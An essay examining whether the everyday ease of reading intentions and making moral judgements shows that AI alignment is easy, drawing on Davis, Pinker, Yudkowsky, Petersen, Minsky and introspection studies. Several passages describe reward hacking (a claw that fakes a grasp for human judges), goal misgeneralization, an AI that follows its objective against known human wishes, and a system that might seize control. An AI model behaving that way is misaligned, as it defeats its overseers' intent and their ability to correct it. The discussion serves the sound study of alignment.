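# Why introspective ease misleads estimates of alignment difficulty

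## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. People disagree widely about how hard this will be. One reason to expect it to be easy is that people understand each other's wishes, explain each other's behaviour and tell right from wrong with very little effort, which suggests that a capable machine should manage it too. The question is whether the ease people feel indicates how hard the task is for those who build the machines.

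An office worker says to a colleague, "clear my afternoon." The colleague opens the worker's calendar and knows almost at once what to do. The weekly catch-up can move to Thursday, and the software demonstration can move to any day. The dentist appointment stays, and so does the interview with a candidate who has flown in for it, or at least the colleague asks before moving it. The colleague wouldn't think of deleting the entries without telling the other people in them, although that would be faster. The worker said none of this, and the colleague would have trouble writing down the rule that sorted the meetings.

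Inferring from the colleague's words that she wants free hours takes *intent attribution*, which means working out what someone is trying to do from what they do or say. It is one use of *folk psychology*, the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, which psychologists also call theory of mind. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), a person with this ability can attribute states such as belief and desire to others, can attribute particular contents to those states, and has some grasp of how the states relate to each other. If the colleague has mixed up her dates, the listener needs all three abilities to work out that she wants the afternoon free but believes the interview is tomorrow, so her instruction probably does not cover it.

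The listener also sees that it would be shabby to send the candidate home, and worse to invent an excuse. These are judgements of *commonsense morality*, or commonsense ethics, which people make without consulting a theory of right and wrong. They rely on folk psychology. We judge someone who cancels the interview out of spite more harshly than someone who mistakenly believes the candidate has withdrawn, even though the interview is cancelled either way.

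### The argument from ease

*Felt ease* is the subjective effortlessness of an ability, as the person using it would report it. The *argument from ease* is the inference from "people do this without effort" to "a machine will learn it cheaply". With its hidden step and its usual destination written in, it is a chain of four claims:

1. The ability feels effortless to the people who have it.
2. So it is simple.
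3. So a machine will acquire it cheaply.
4. So alignment is easy.

Each link can fail while the others hold. The opening claim may be true only of ordinary cases, such as sorting a calendar. Deciding whether to tell a friend about their spouse's affair doesn't feel easy. People can also have trouble knowing what they themselves want. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik gives the example of scrolling through bad news when she would rather be writing her column, and asks how a computer could figure out what people really want when they don't know themselves.

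Inferring that a process is simple because it feels effortless mistakes a report about awareness for a report about machinery. Digestion, for example, feels effortless but is complex. Philosophers differ over how much machinery folk psychology involves. Rosenberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it "so simple and mind-numbingly obvious" that he hesitates to call it a theory, while many others think it relies on a whole network of psychological laws.

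If we infer that an ability will be easy to give a machine because it is simple for a person, we assume that the machine starts out with whatever makes the ability simple for the person. Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often do better at what people find hard than at what people find easy, is a reason to examine this inference closely. But the inference can also be wrong in a way that supports optimism, since a machine with enough examples could easily learn even a very complicated ability.

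As for the last step, a person or a machine can read someone's intentions well without using that ability on their behalf. A confidence trickster, for example, reads other people's intentions superbly and uses that ability to cheat them.

A failed step in this argument would not show that alignment is hard, because alignment might be easy for reasons unrelated to how anything feels. An optimist could also drop the first two claims and defend the third with evidence of what machines have learned.

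### Alignment and value learning

The strength of the fourth claim depends on what "alignment" means, and researchers use the word in several ways. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals. *Task Reliability* means that an AI does what people want it to do. *Social Judiciousness* means that its outputs, in the settings where people actually use it, do not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. *Takeover Avoidance* means that a system does not optimise for undesirable effects in the real world, and is motivated by the fear that very capable future systems will escape human control. "Alignment is easy" is a much stronger claim about a system that could outwit the people overseeing it than about a program that answers email as instructed. A definition based on what designers and users intend, in both unforeseen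 and familiar situations, covers both systems but leaves out most of the social questions.

*Value learning* is an approach to alignment in which a machine acquires human values from data, behaviour or feedback instead of from hand-written rules. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) explains why writing the rules by hand looks unpromising. If a powerful system is told to cure cancer, nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. To exclude such actions one by one, a programmer would have to think of them all. Soares compares this to recognising cats in videos, where a formal test is difficult if not impossible to write, so programmers train a recogniser on examples. Perhaps they could train a system on examples of good and bad outcomes in the same way.

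### What a machine learns, and from what

In this literature, an agent is anything that acts, such as a chess program, a robot, or software with access to a calendar. Its *policy* is the full rule for what it does in each situation. A calendar program's policy includes what it would do if the building were on fire, even if that never happens. An observer sees the policy at work only in the situations that arise.

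A *reward function* is a rule that scores states or actions. Researchers use the term for two easily confused things: the score that trains an agent, which developers write or build, and a formal model of what a person wants. Inferring such a model from the person's observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call the training score misspecified when it fails to match what the designer prefers. They retell the case of a simulated claw that human judges were supposed to reward for grabbing a ball. Training produced a policy that placed the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the judges rewarded it. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing while defeating its purpose.

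A *prior* is what a learner assumes before it sees any data. Every learner needs one, because more than one rule always fits a finite record. Suppose a program has watched the colleague move two meetings, both half-hour catch-ups before three o'clock. "Catch-ups can move", "short meetings can move" and "anything before three can move" fit the record equally well. Soares repeats an old parable about a classifier meant to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the classifier learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

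In a brain or a neural network, built-in structure fixes part of the prior. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two different settings of a network can do equally well on the training data and then behave differently on new data. Which one training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases (its leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random values it started from. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* proposes that people have an "empathy module", much the same from one human to the next, that lets them model each other's motives and rationality. If such a module exists, it gave the listener in the office a great deal of help before the colleague spoke.

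Language models are the AI systems most relevant to the argument from ease, and developers make them in stages. They begin with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In *pretraining*, the network receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the connections so that the network gives the actual continuation a slightly higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining repeats this for billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given.

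Continuing text well may require some understanding of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a short story that a base model helped to write. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been quietly pursuing it himself, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce that ending, they argue, the model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want. If so, some folk psychology is a by-product of learning to predict text. It then comes "cheaply", as the third claim puts it, only in the sense that nobody paid extra for it, since the whole system may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

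*Post-training* is the further training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers may use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller set of examples chosen for the purpose. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score can come from human judgements of which answers are better, or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct. Marks and colleagues think of post-training as refining one character, the helpful Assistant, out of the many that the model learned to simulate in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

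### Three problems under one name

"Learning human values" can mean representing them, being motivated by them, or staying motivated by them in new situations. A system could represent human values without being motivated by them, or be motivated by them at first but lose that motivation in new situations.

A system represents values if it contains an accurate picture of what people want. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions, so a machine must predict the rest from a limited sample. He calls this the value generalization problem. For example, a calendar program may have to predict how its user would choose between a client and a funeral when it has only recorded her rescheduling a hundred meetings, none of which involved that choice.

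Being moved by values means that the picture steers what the system does. Soares compares this with evolution. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction without concluding that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them and still want what they wanted before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same possibility for machines, that an AI might recognise what people really want and still follow the objective they gave it. In the office example, the program would accurately predict how angry the colleague will be about the interview and cancel it anyway, because its reward function counts empty hours. Good behaviour in training does not show that values move a system, because reinforcement learning rewards the system for what it does and leaves why it does it largely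 unknown.

Whether an agent stays moved by its values depends on what happens when circumstances change. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent in a simulated world that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot that already knew the order was also present, and following it worked very well. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that one too, skilfully avoiding obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, even though its observations included those penalties. The reward function was correct throughout. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skill carries over to the new situation but the intended goal does not. It differs from plain incompetence, which they produced by flipping the agent's view upside down, causing it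 to get stuck near the top of the map.

The change can also come from inside the learner. Soares imagines programmers who want a machine to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The machine later develops a better model of physics, based on protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model contains nothing labelled "atom", and unless something reconnects the old goal to it, the machine may become indifferent between nearly all outcomes.

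Finally, developers cannot rehearse some new situations. They cannot give a powerful system a real opportunity to seize control to find out whether it would decline, because if it didn't, they might not be able to try again. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and regards it as the central difficulty in controlling an advanced AI's motivations. He doesn't think the difficulty has to be fatal on its own. For example, he is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, even though Bob has never had one.

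## Arguments that value learning is easy because people find it easy

Hardly anyone in the published debate explicitly argues that value learning is easy because people find it easy. Optimists usually make similar arguments, for instance that a sufficiently intelligent machine would inevitably understand people, or that ordinary parents already instil values with fairly crude methods. Only some of these arguments rely on how easy the task feels to people.

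### Moral understanding as part of general competence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI far more capable than people might bring disaster, and that giving it acceptable goals would be very hard. The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed the book that year and thought Bostrom had exaggerated the second problem. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, calls understanding ethics, as people now understand it, "actually one of the easier problems facing AI". His reasoning runs roughly like this:

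1. The superintelligence that Bostrom fears can follow stories and manipulate people.
2. Nothing can do these things well without a good understanding of what people consider moral.
3. So the superintelligence will understand human morality.
4. Once it does, there is no obvious technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality.
5. So giving it an ethical point of view is not especially hard.

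To support the second premise, Davis points out that an AI that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people. He finds some truth in the idea, central to *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, that failing to understand people's moral standards is a strategic weakness. Confidence tricksters support his point, but they also cast some doubt on the fourth premise.

The first three steps don't depend on how anything feels, but they establish less than Davis wants. If following a story requires moral understanding, then moral understanding can't be harder to build than the whole ability to follow stories, though that ability might still be very hard to build. The fourth step rests on Davis finding it "hard to see" what the difficulty would be, and felt ease may partly explain why. Most people who understand that stealing is wrong also have some wish not to steal, so it is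 easy to overlook that a designer might have to supply the wish separately.

Davis also answers Bostrom's argument that a programmer would have to define happiness using mathematical operators and memory addresses, because computer languages have no built-in term for it. Bostrom adds that computer vision is already very complex, and infers that programming ethics must be almost hopeless. Davis replies that vision is a central problem of AI, which Bostrom assumes someone will have solved by the time a superintelligence exists. If complexity doesn't stop machines from seeing, Davis sees no reason why it should stop them from understanding ethics.

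This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine can have only the concepts programmers write by hand. But Bostrom also looks to learning as an alternative to hand-written goals, so he and the reviewer disagree less than the tone of the review suggests. The comparison also covers only whether the machine would understand, not whether it would act on that understanding.

Davis then proposes that the designers choose some admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the AI has read on the web, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences. Davis offers the rule only as a minimum, to keep a superintelligence from exterminating or enslaving everyone, and admits that it requires an AI with very powerful understanding. He doesn't want the AI to look for a better morality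 than ours, because it might decide that humans are vermin and replace them with a worthier species. He would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

Davis lists among the rule's advantages that it parallels one of the ways people gain a moral sense and that it is easy to explain to people. This is the closest he comes to the argument from ease. The rule takes one sentence to explain because the listener already knows a great deal, including how to extend a dead person's opinions to things that person never encountered. A machine would need that knowledge too. The designers' choice of people would also matter a lot, because in 1700 many respected people saw nothing wrong with slavery, which is one of the things Davis wants the rule to prevent.

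### Instructions that a brilliant system would not misread

The psychologist Steven Pinker focuses on reading intentions. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he considers stories in which an AI causes disaster by following an instruction too literally. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Gary Marcus had already used the dopamine drip in the *New Yorker*, and a critic named Loosemore had attacked the scenario before Pinker did. After long discussions, Sotala came to think that Loosemore had an important point (*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, 2015).

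Pinker thinks the stories refute themselves, for two reasons. One concerns the engineers, who would have to be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The other concerns the AI:

1. The AI in these stories is brilliant enough to rewire brains and transmute elements.
2. Intelligence includes the ability to interpret what a speaker intends in context, and to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.
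3. So an AI that brilliant would not blunder over what its instructions meant.
4. The disasters depend on such a blunder.
5. So the stories are incoherent.

To illustrate the second premise, Pinker imagines a robot in a television comedy that hears "Grab the waiter" and lifts the maître d' over its head. The joke works because no adult would make that mistake, so the example is persuasive partly because the instruction feels easy to understand, though the premise doesn't depend on that feeling. Pinker doesn't believe that whatever people find easy is easy to build. In the same text, he calls driving a car an easier engineering problem than unloading a dishwasher or changing a nappy.

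Pinker's argument and the first half of Davis's therefore don't need introspection. They can rest on the claim that any system able to negotiate a contract or win over a hostile audience must be able to work out what people want and what they would object to. A researcher could test this by looking for a system that can negotiate or persuade without being able to work out these things. How much effort people feel when they use this ability, and how much machinery it takes, would make no difference.

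Pinker's own account of intelligence, however, weakens the third step. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", separate modules with separate kinds of knowledge, and says that a computer may have some and lack others. A machine could then presumably be superb at chemistry and hopeless at conversation. His argument requires these abilities to occur together, at least in a system as powerful as the one in the stories. That is plausible for an AI that has to get its way among people, as Davis argues, but less plausible for one that only designs molecules.

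The fourth step is even weaker. Pinker writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" to explain why a superintelligence need not want to dominate anyone. By the same reasoning, it need not want what its instructor meant, so it could understand the instruction and still flood the town.

Pinker repeated the argument in nearly the same words in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), and put more weight on testing. He notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments learned from accidents. This is a separate reason for optimism, and it depends on how well developers can test an AI before relying on it.

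### The burning building

In the classic counterargument, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the reader imagines sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother trapped inside. The reader owns an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns, so the reader shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air, rapidly increasing the distance.

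The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Forbidding that would leave other gaps, because the user wants her alive, unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with her friends. The user would accept the family dog dying while saving her, but would prefer that it survived. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

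He also explains why the wish sounded safe. Someone who asks for help getting their mother out never thinks of blowing up the building because, as he puts it, "you don't even consider the plans that you assign extreme negative values". If he is right, the request seems simpler than it is because the speaker's values rule out the terrible ways of fulfilling it before any of them come to mind.

Experts can make the same mistake. Yudkowsky recalls some early biologists who thought that selection for small populations would lead animals to limit their own breeding. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, it produced cannibalism, especially of immature females. Cannibals leave more offspring than animals that limit their breeding, but the biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

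In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story is not a prediction that AI will misunderstand people. Readers can easily take it for one, and Pinker then looks like the perfect reply. Yudkowsky says that the pump isn't an AI and that his point is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all of a person's judgements. That length is finite but not small. He says it matters for what a designer must get a superintelligence to want, not for what the superintelligence could understand or predict.

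Some retellings went further. *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular one, warns that a mind with a different architecture won't share our common sense and "wouldn't know what not to do". Davis and Pinker have a good answer to that claim but not to Yudkowsky's, because the pump does exactly what its setting requires, so no misunderstanding is involved.

Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for systems that push a measure as far as it will go, because the user in his story asks for as much distance as possible, which favours extreme outcomes. Suppose instead that the pump reset time only if the mother was still inside after twenty minutes, and that the chance of firefighters carrying her out by then was one in ten, while the chance of an explosion throwing her out was one in a million. The pump would leave those two chances in the same proportion, so the firefighters would remain 100,000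 times more likely than the explosion. They might carry out her body, since the wish didn't require her to be alive, but the building would probably stay standing.

It is also unclear how much difficulty the complexity adds. Arbital's article *Complexity of value* grants that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right thing were very simple to encode. An optimist can reply that nobody has to encode it by hand if the machine has already learned a good model of what people want. This would reduce the work of describing human values, but the designers would still have to make the machine act on that model.

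### Children as evidence

Most children acquire a morality without their parents writing one out for them. Gopnik says that humans have always faced the alignment problem, because every generation has to raise "autonomous, intelligent beings" who share its values but can also revise or reject them. She thinks AI researchers should study how caregivers do this.

Gopnik calls extending one's own interests to include another person's a challenging cognitive task, so hers is not quite an argument from ease. She complains that scholars undervalue the intelligence of care, and adds that anyone who has raised a teenager knows that the alignment problem looms large in everyday life. She also wants something other than obedience, so a child who grows up to reject some of her parents' values may be a success by Gopnik's standard. An AI that rejected its designers' values, though, would alarm most people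 working on alignment.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue in *AI is easy to control* that developers should find it easier to instil values in an AI than parents do in a child. They reason that most people turn out reasonably pro-social even though parents can't inspect or adjust a child's brain and have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments. Developers can read every connection in a neural network and calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want. Byrnes (2023) quotes and disputes this argument in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

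They don't claim that upbringing is reliable. Children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents tell them, and plenty of adults are selfish when they can get away with it. The argument depends on the observation that the results of upbringing in other people seem good for such crude methods, not on moral judgement feeling effortless.

The weak point is the assumption that the methods deserve the credit. Byrnes thinks most of it belongs to evolved innate drives, and finds it almost as absurd to credit parents with a child's kindness as with its four-chambered heart. Pope and Belrose also stress that these drives are fairly simple. Byrnes agrees, guessing that the part behind compassion would take perhaps hundreds of lines of code, but he says nobody knows what those lines are. If he is right, the drives' simplicity doesn't make them easy to build into a machine, because engineers can't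 copy a mechanism they haven't found.

Adults also behave well partly because of the people around them. *Alignment is social* describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for the good of others, a problem that continues long after childhood. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that social norms and institutions still don't constrain AI systems. An adult who wants to cheat his employer has to consider the auditors, the police and his reputation. His honesty is therefore weak evidence of how well his parents raised him, and weaker evidence of how an AI with no reason to worry about these things would behave.

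Childhood does show that value learning is possible. Many people care about others, so some physical process produces minds that do, and researchers can study it even if they don't yet know which parts matter. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, includes among his proposals an AI that would acquire values much as humans appear to, starting with some machinery for forming new values from experience. But childhood doesn't show how much of that machinery a designer would have to supply.

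### Learning a goal by reasoning about it

The philosopher Steve Petersen makes no appeal to ease. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the complexity that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and tries to turn it into a reason for hope. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program in advance, he argues. Do staples count? What about clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips? A superintelligence with a goal like this would have to learn what the goal was. In outline, his argument is:

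1. Nobody can write out a complex final goal in advance, so a superintelligence must learn it.
2. The best way to learn a final goal is to look for coherence among one's possible goals and one's beliefs about the world.
3. Coherence requires an agent to take account of the goals of its future selves and other successors.
4. It also requires the agent to take account of its predecessors' goals, including those of the people who designed it.
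5. Reasoning from everyone's goals to a coherent whole is ethical reasoning, or very near it.
6. So a superintelligence that has to learn a complex goal will probably be ethical.

The second step answers a puzzle about final goals, which an agent seeks for their own sake. An agent can learn that mining ore is a bad way to get paperclips, because it can check how many paperclips result. But if it has a reason to revise the paperclip goal itself, whatever supplied that reason seems to have been the real final goal, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. Petersen replies that people do seem to learn what they ultimately want. Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he is better for it. Petersen suggests that coherence can guide such a change without being a further goal.

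Petersen thinks one of Bostrom's favoured proposals already works this way. The AI considers many possible rules for scoring outcomes, estimates how likely each is to be right, and averages their scores, weighted by those estimates. Suppose it gives a 70% chance to a rule that awards one point to each usable paperclip and nothing to anything else, and a 30% chance to a rule that awards one point to anything shaped like a paperclip. A usable clip then scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.3. As the AI learns more about why people make paperclips, the useless clip's score should fall. Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify the standard the AI would use to decide which rule is right.

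To defend the third step, Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday and so books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. When Tuesday arrives, she will care and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen considers this incoherent, and infers that a coherent agent plans as if it were cooperating with its later selves. Software can copy and split itself, so for an AI the distinction between a later self and a separate descendant would be unclear. He thinks the distinction between its own goals and its makers' would be unclear in the same way, which leads him to the fourth step.

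That step looks the most doubtful. An agent has reason to want its successors to share its goals, since they will then help to achieve them, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals, just as the people in Soares's comparison don't adopt evolution's. Petersen also acknowledges a worry about coherence itself. Allan Gibbard has suggested that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering, so the argument has to depend mostly on the links between agents.

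Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. Six independent claims that are each 82% likely have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to need no learning. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and a machine set to maximise the number of them became superintelligent, he writes that "we would still be in serious trouble".

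## What introspection reports and what it leaves out

Multiplying 47 by 86 in your head is hard work, while hearing that a friend's "I'm fine" means she is annoyed takes no noticeable effort. Yet a pocket calculator can do the multiplication, and a schoolchild can write out the method on half a page, but nobody has written out the method for hearing annoyance. The effort you feel when using an ability is a poor guide to what an engineer would need to build it.

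### Four costs of an ability

An ability has at least four costs, and the argument from ease runs them together:

- The *attention cost* is how much of a person's attention the task takes up while they are doing it.
- The *learning cost* is how much experience and practice it took to acquire the ability.
- The *machinery cost* is how much of a brain or computer has to work when the ability is in use.
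- The *description cost* is how long a full account of the ability would be, if the reader had no common sense with which to fill the gaps. Yudkowsky's algorithmic complexity is a precise version of this.

Felt effort roughly tracks how much attention a task requires. A driver can chat easily on an empty road but goes quiet when merging into heavy traffic. The other three requirements produce no feeling of their own while someone is doing the task. Someone learning to touch-type hunts for every letter, and a few months later thinks only about the words. Typing now feels easy, even though learning it took many hours of practice and the keyboard has as many keys as before.

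The burdens also fall on different people. A programmer who writes rules by hand has to worry about how much the rules must describe. The developers of a language model mostly avoid that problem through training, but they still pay for the examples and the chips.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best" in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). His example was a machine that he and Seymour Papert began working on in the late 1960s, which was meant to build with children's blocks using a mechanical hand and a television camera. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. Even the rule that you shouldn't take a block out of the tower to make the tower taller, which nobody would think to tell a child, was a problem. Minsky guessed that thousands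 or perhaps millions of little processes lie behind this sort of common sense. He added that we notice simple processes that work badly more than complex ones that work perfectly, as we should expect if attention goes to whatever is going wrong.

Minsky had made much the same point four years earlier in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), which compares two programs written by hand. James Slagle's program solved calculus problems well enough to get an A on an MIT exam, and contained about 100 facts. Terry Winograd's program moved toy blocks around, and needed about 1,000 fragments of knowledge. By these rough counts of two particular programs, the child's game took around ten times as much knowledge to describe as the college exam.

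In the same article, Minsky suggests why so much stays hidden. He suspects that the mind contains thousands of "censors", which learn from past mistakes and block bad ideas. To save time, a censor has to block an idea before the person has it, so the person never notices. If he is right, a censor would explain why nobody thinks of blowing up the burning building in Yudkowsky's example.

Some processes that feel effortless are simple, so Minsky's remark should not be treated as a rule that whatever feels effortless must be complicated. When a doctor taps your knee and your leg kicks, you feel no effort, and the circuit responsible is about as simple as the nervous system gets. A sensory nerve cell connects directly to the one that makes the muscle contract.

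### Reports about one's own choices

Minsky was generalising from robots. Psychologists have tested people's knowledge of their own thinking more directly, most famously Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They repeat the psychologist George Miller's example of a person who is asked for their mother's maiden name and answers at once, but can only say that it just came to them when asked how they came up with it. Earlier researchers had found that people are aware of almost nothing in perception and memory except the results. Nisbett and Wilson argue that judgements and choices are similar, and that people don't notice how little they are aware of because they can always produce an explanation.

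In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it. The researchers found this effect by accident, during a failed attempt to influence people with smells.

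In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later answered questions such as "name a detergent", for which the target answer was Tide. On average, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

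In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people credited the wrong cause even when the right one was available. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. Slightly less than a third credited the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played a part.

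Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, much as they would when explaining a stranger's behaviour. Their explanations are sometimes right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they also admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than people's reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that the stocking study asked about the wrong thing. Position was a cause of the decision, and someone could be well aware of making a decision without knowing what caused it. A shopper might accurately report comparing the texture of the stockings and settling on the last pair, and still not know why the last pair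 seemed softer.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent defence of introspection. It describes five studies with 1,144 people. In three of these, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Earlier work usually found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights measured in different ways, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools.

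The difference may be partly because researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the features, when only 40% of these participants did. Many of the others looked at a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only slightly. The participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice and could earn money for accuracy. This is hard to explain if people only infer their reasons from their behaviour, as a stranger would.

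So people probably know more about some of their choices than Nisbett and Wilson allowed, but they know only a summary of how they chose. A participant could report that kitchen quality mattered twice as much as size because the experimenters had already named both features and supplied a value for each. They didn't ask how she would recognise a good kitchen on walking into one, which would require most of the mental processing. Participants were also noticeably worse at reporting how they had combined the features than at reporting how much weight they had given each one.

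Neither set of experiments measured how large the hidden processes are. A preference for the stockings on the right might come from a very simple process, such as a habit of looking at everything before choosing. But the evidence shows that a process can affect a person's choice without the person noticing it, so noticing nothing complicated is a weak reason to think that nothing complicated happened.

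### Explaining how a zip works

People can also misjudge how well they understand familiar objects, not just their own minds. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower.

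People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes, which makes general overconfidence a less likely explanation. Later researchers found the same overestimation in children, and in experts as well as novices.

It is less certain what the fall in the ratings measures. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggest that the two ratings may draw on different kinds of knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker, and who wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Similarly, a participant who is asked about a zip may at first rate how well she can use one. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*,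 also found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion, so people can lower their rating for zips without first discovering a gap in their knowledge of zips.

The first of these criticisms supports the argument from ease almost as well as the original finding does. If people mistake being able to use a zip for knowing how it works, they could easily make the same mistake about an ability they use all day, such as telling whether a colleague is offended. However, the experiments didn't test this, and a zip differs from such an ability in that people can take it apart to see how it works.

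### Verdicts without reasons

The same problem arises in moral judgement. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes a test of it from 2000, in which Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues gave students at the University of Virginia three stories and two requests. The researchers expected the students to reason calmly about the first story, in which a man steals a drug to save his wife. The other stories were about cannibalism and about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. The researchers also asked the students to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls.

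Most people said at once that Julie and Mark did wrong, and then looked for a reason. When participants mentioned deformed children, the interviewer pointed out that the couple had used contraception. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes how this continued until participants ran out of reasons. Some still said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that moral judgement usually begins with an intuition, "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", without any awareness of weighing evidence.

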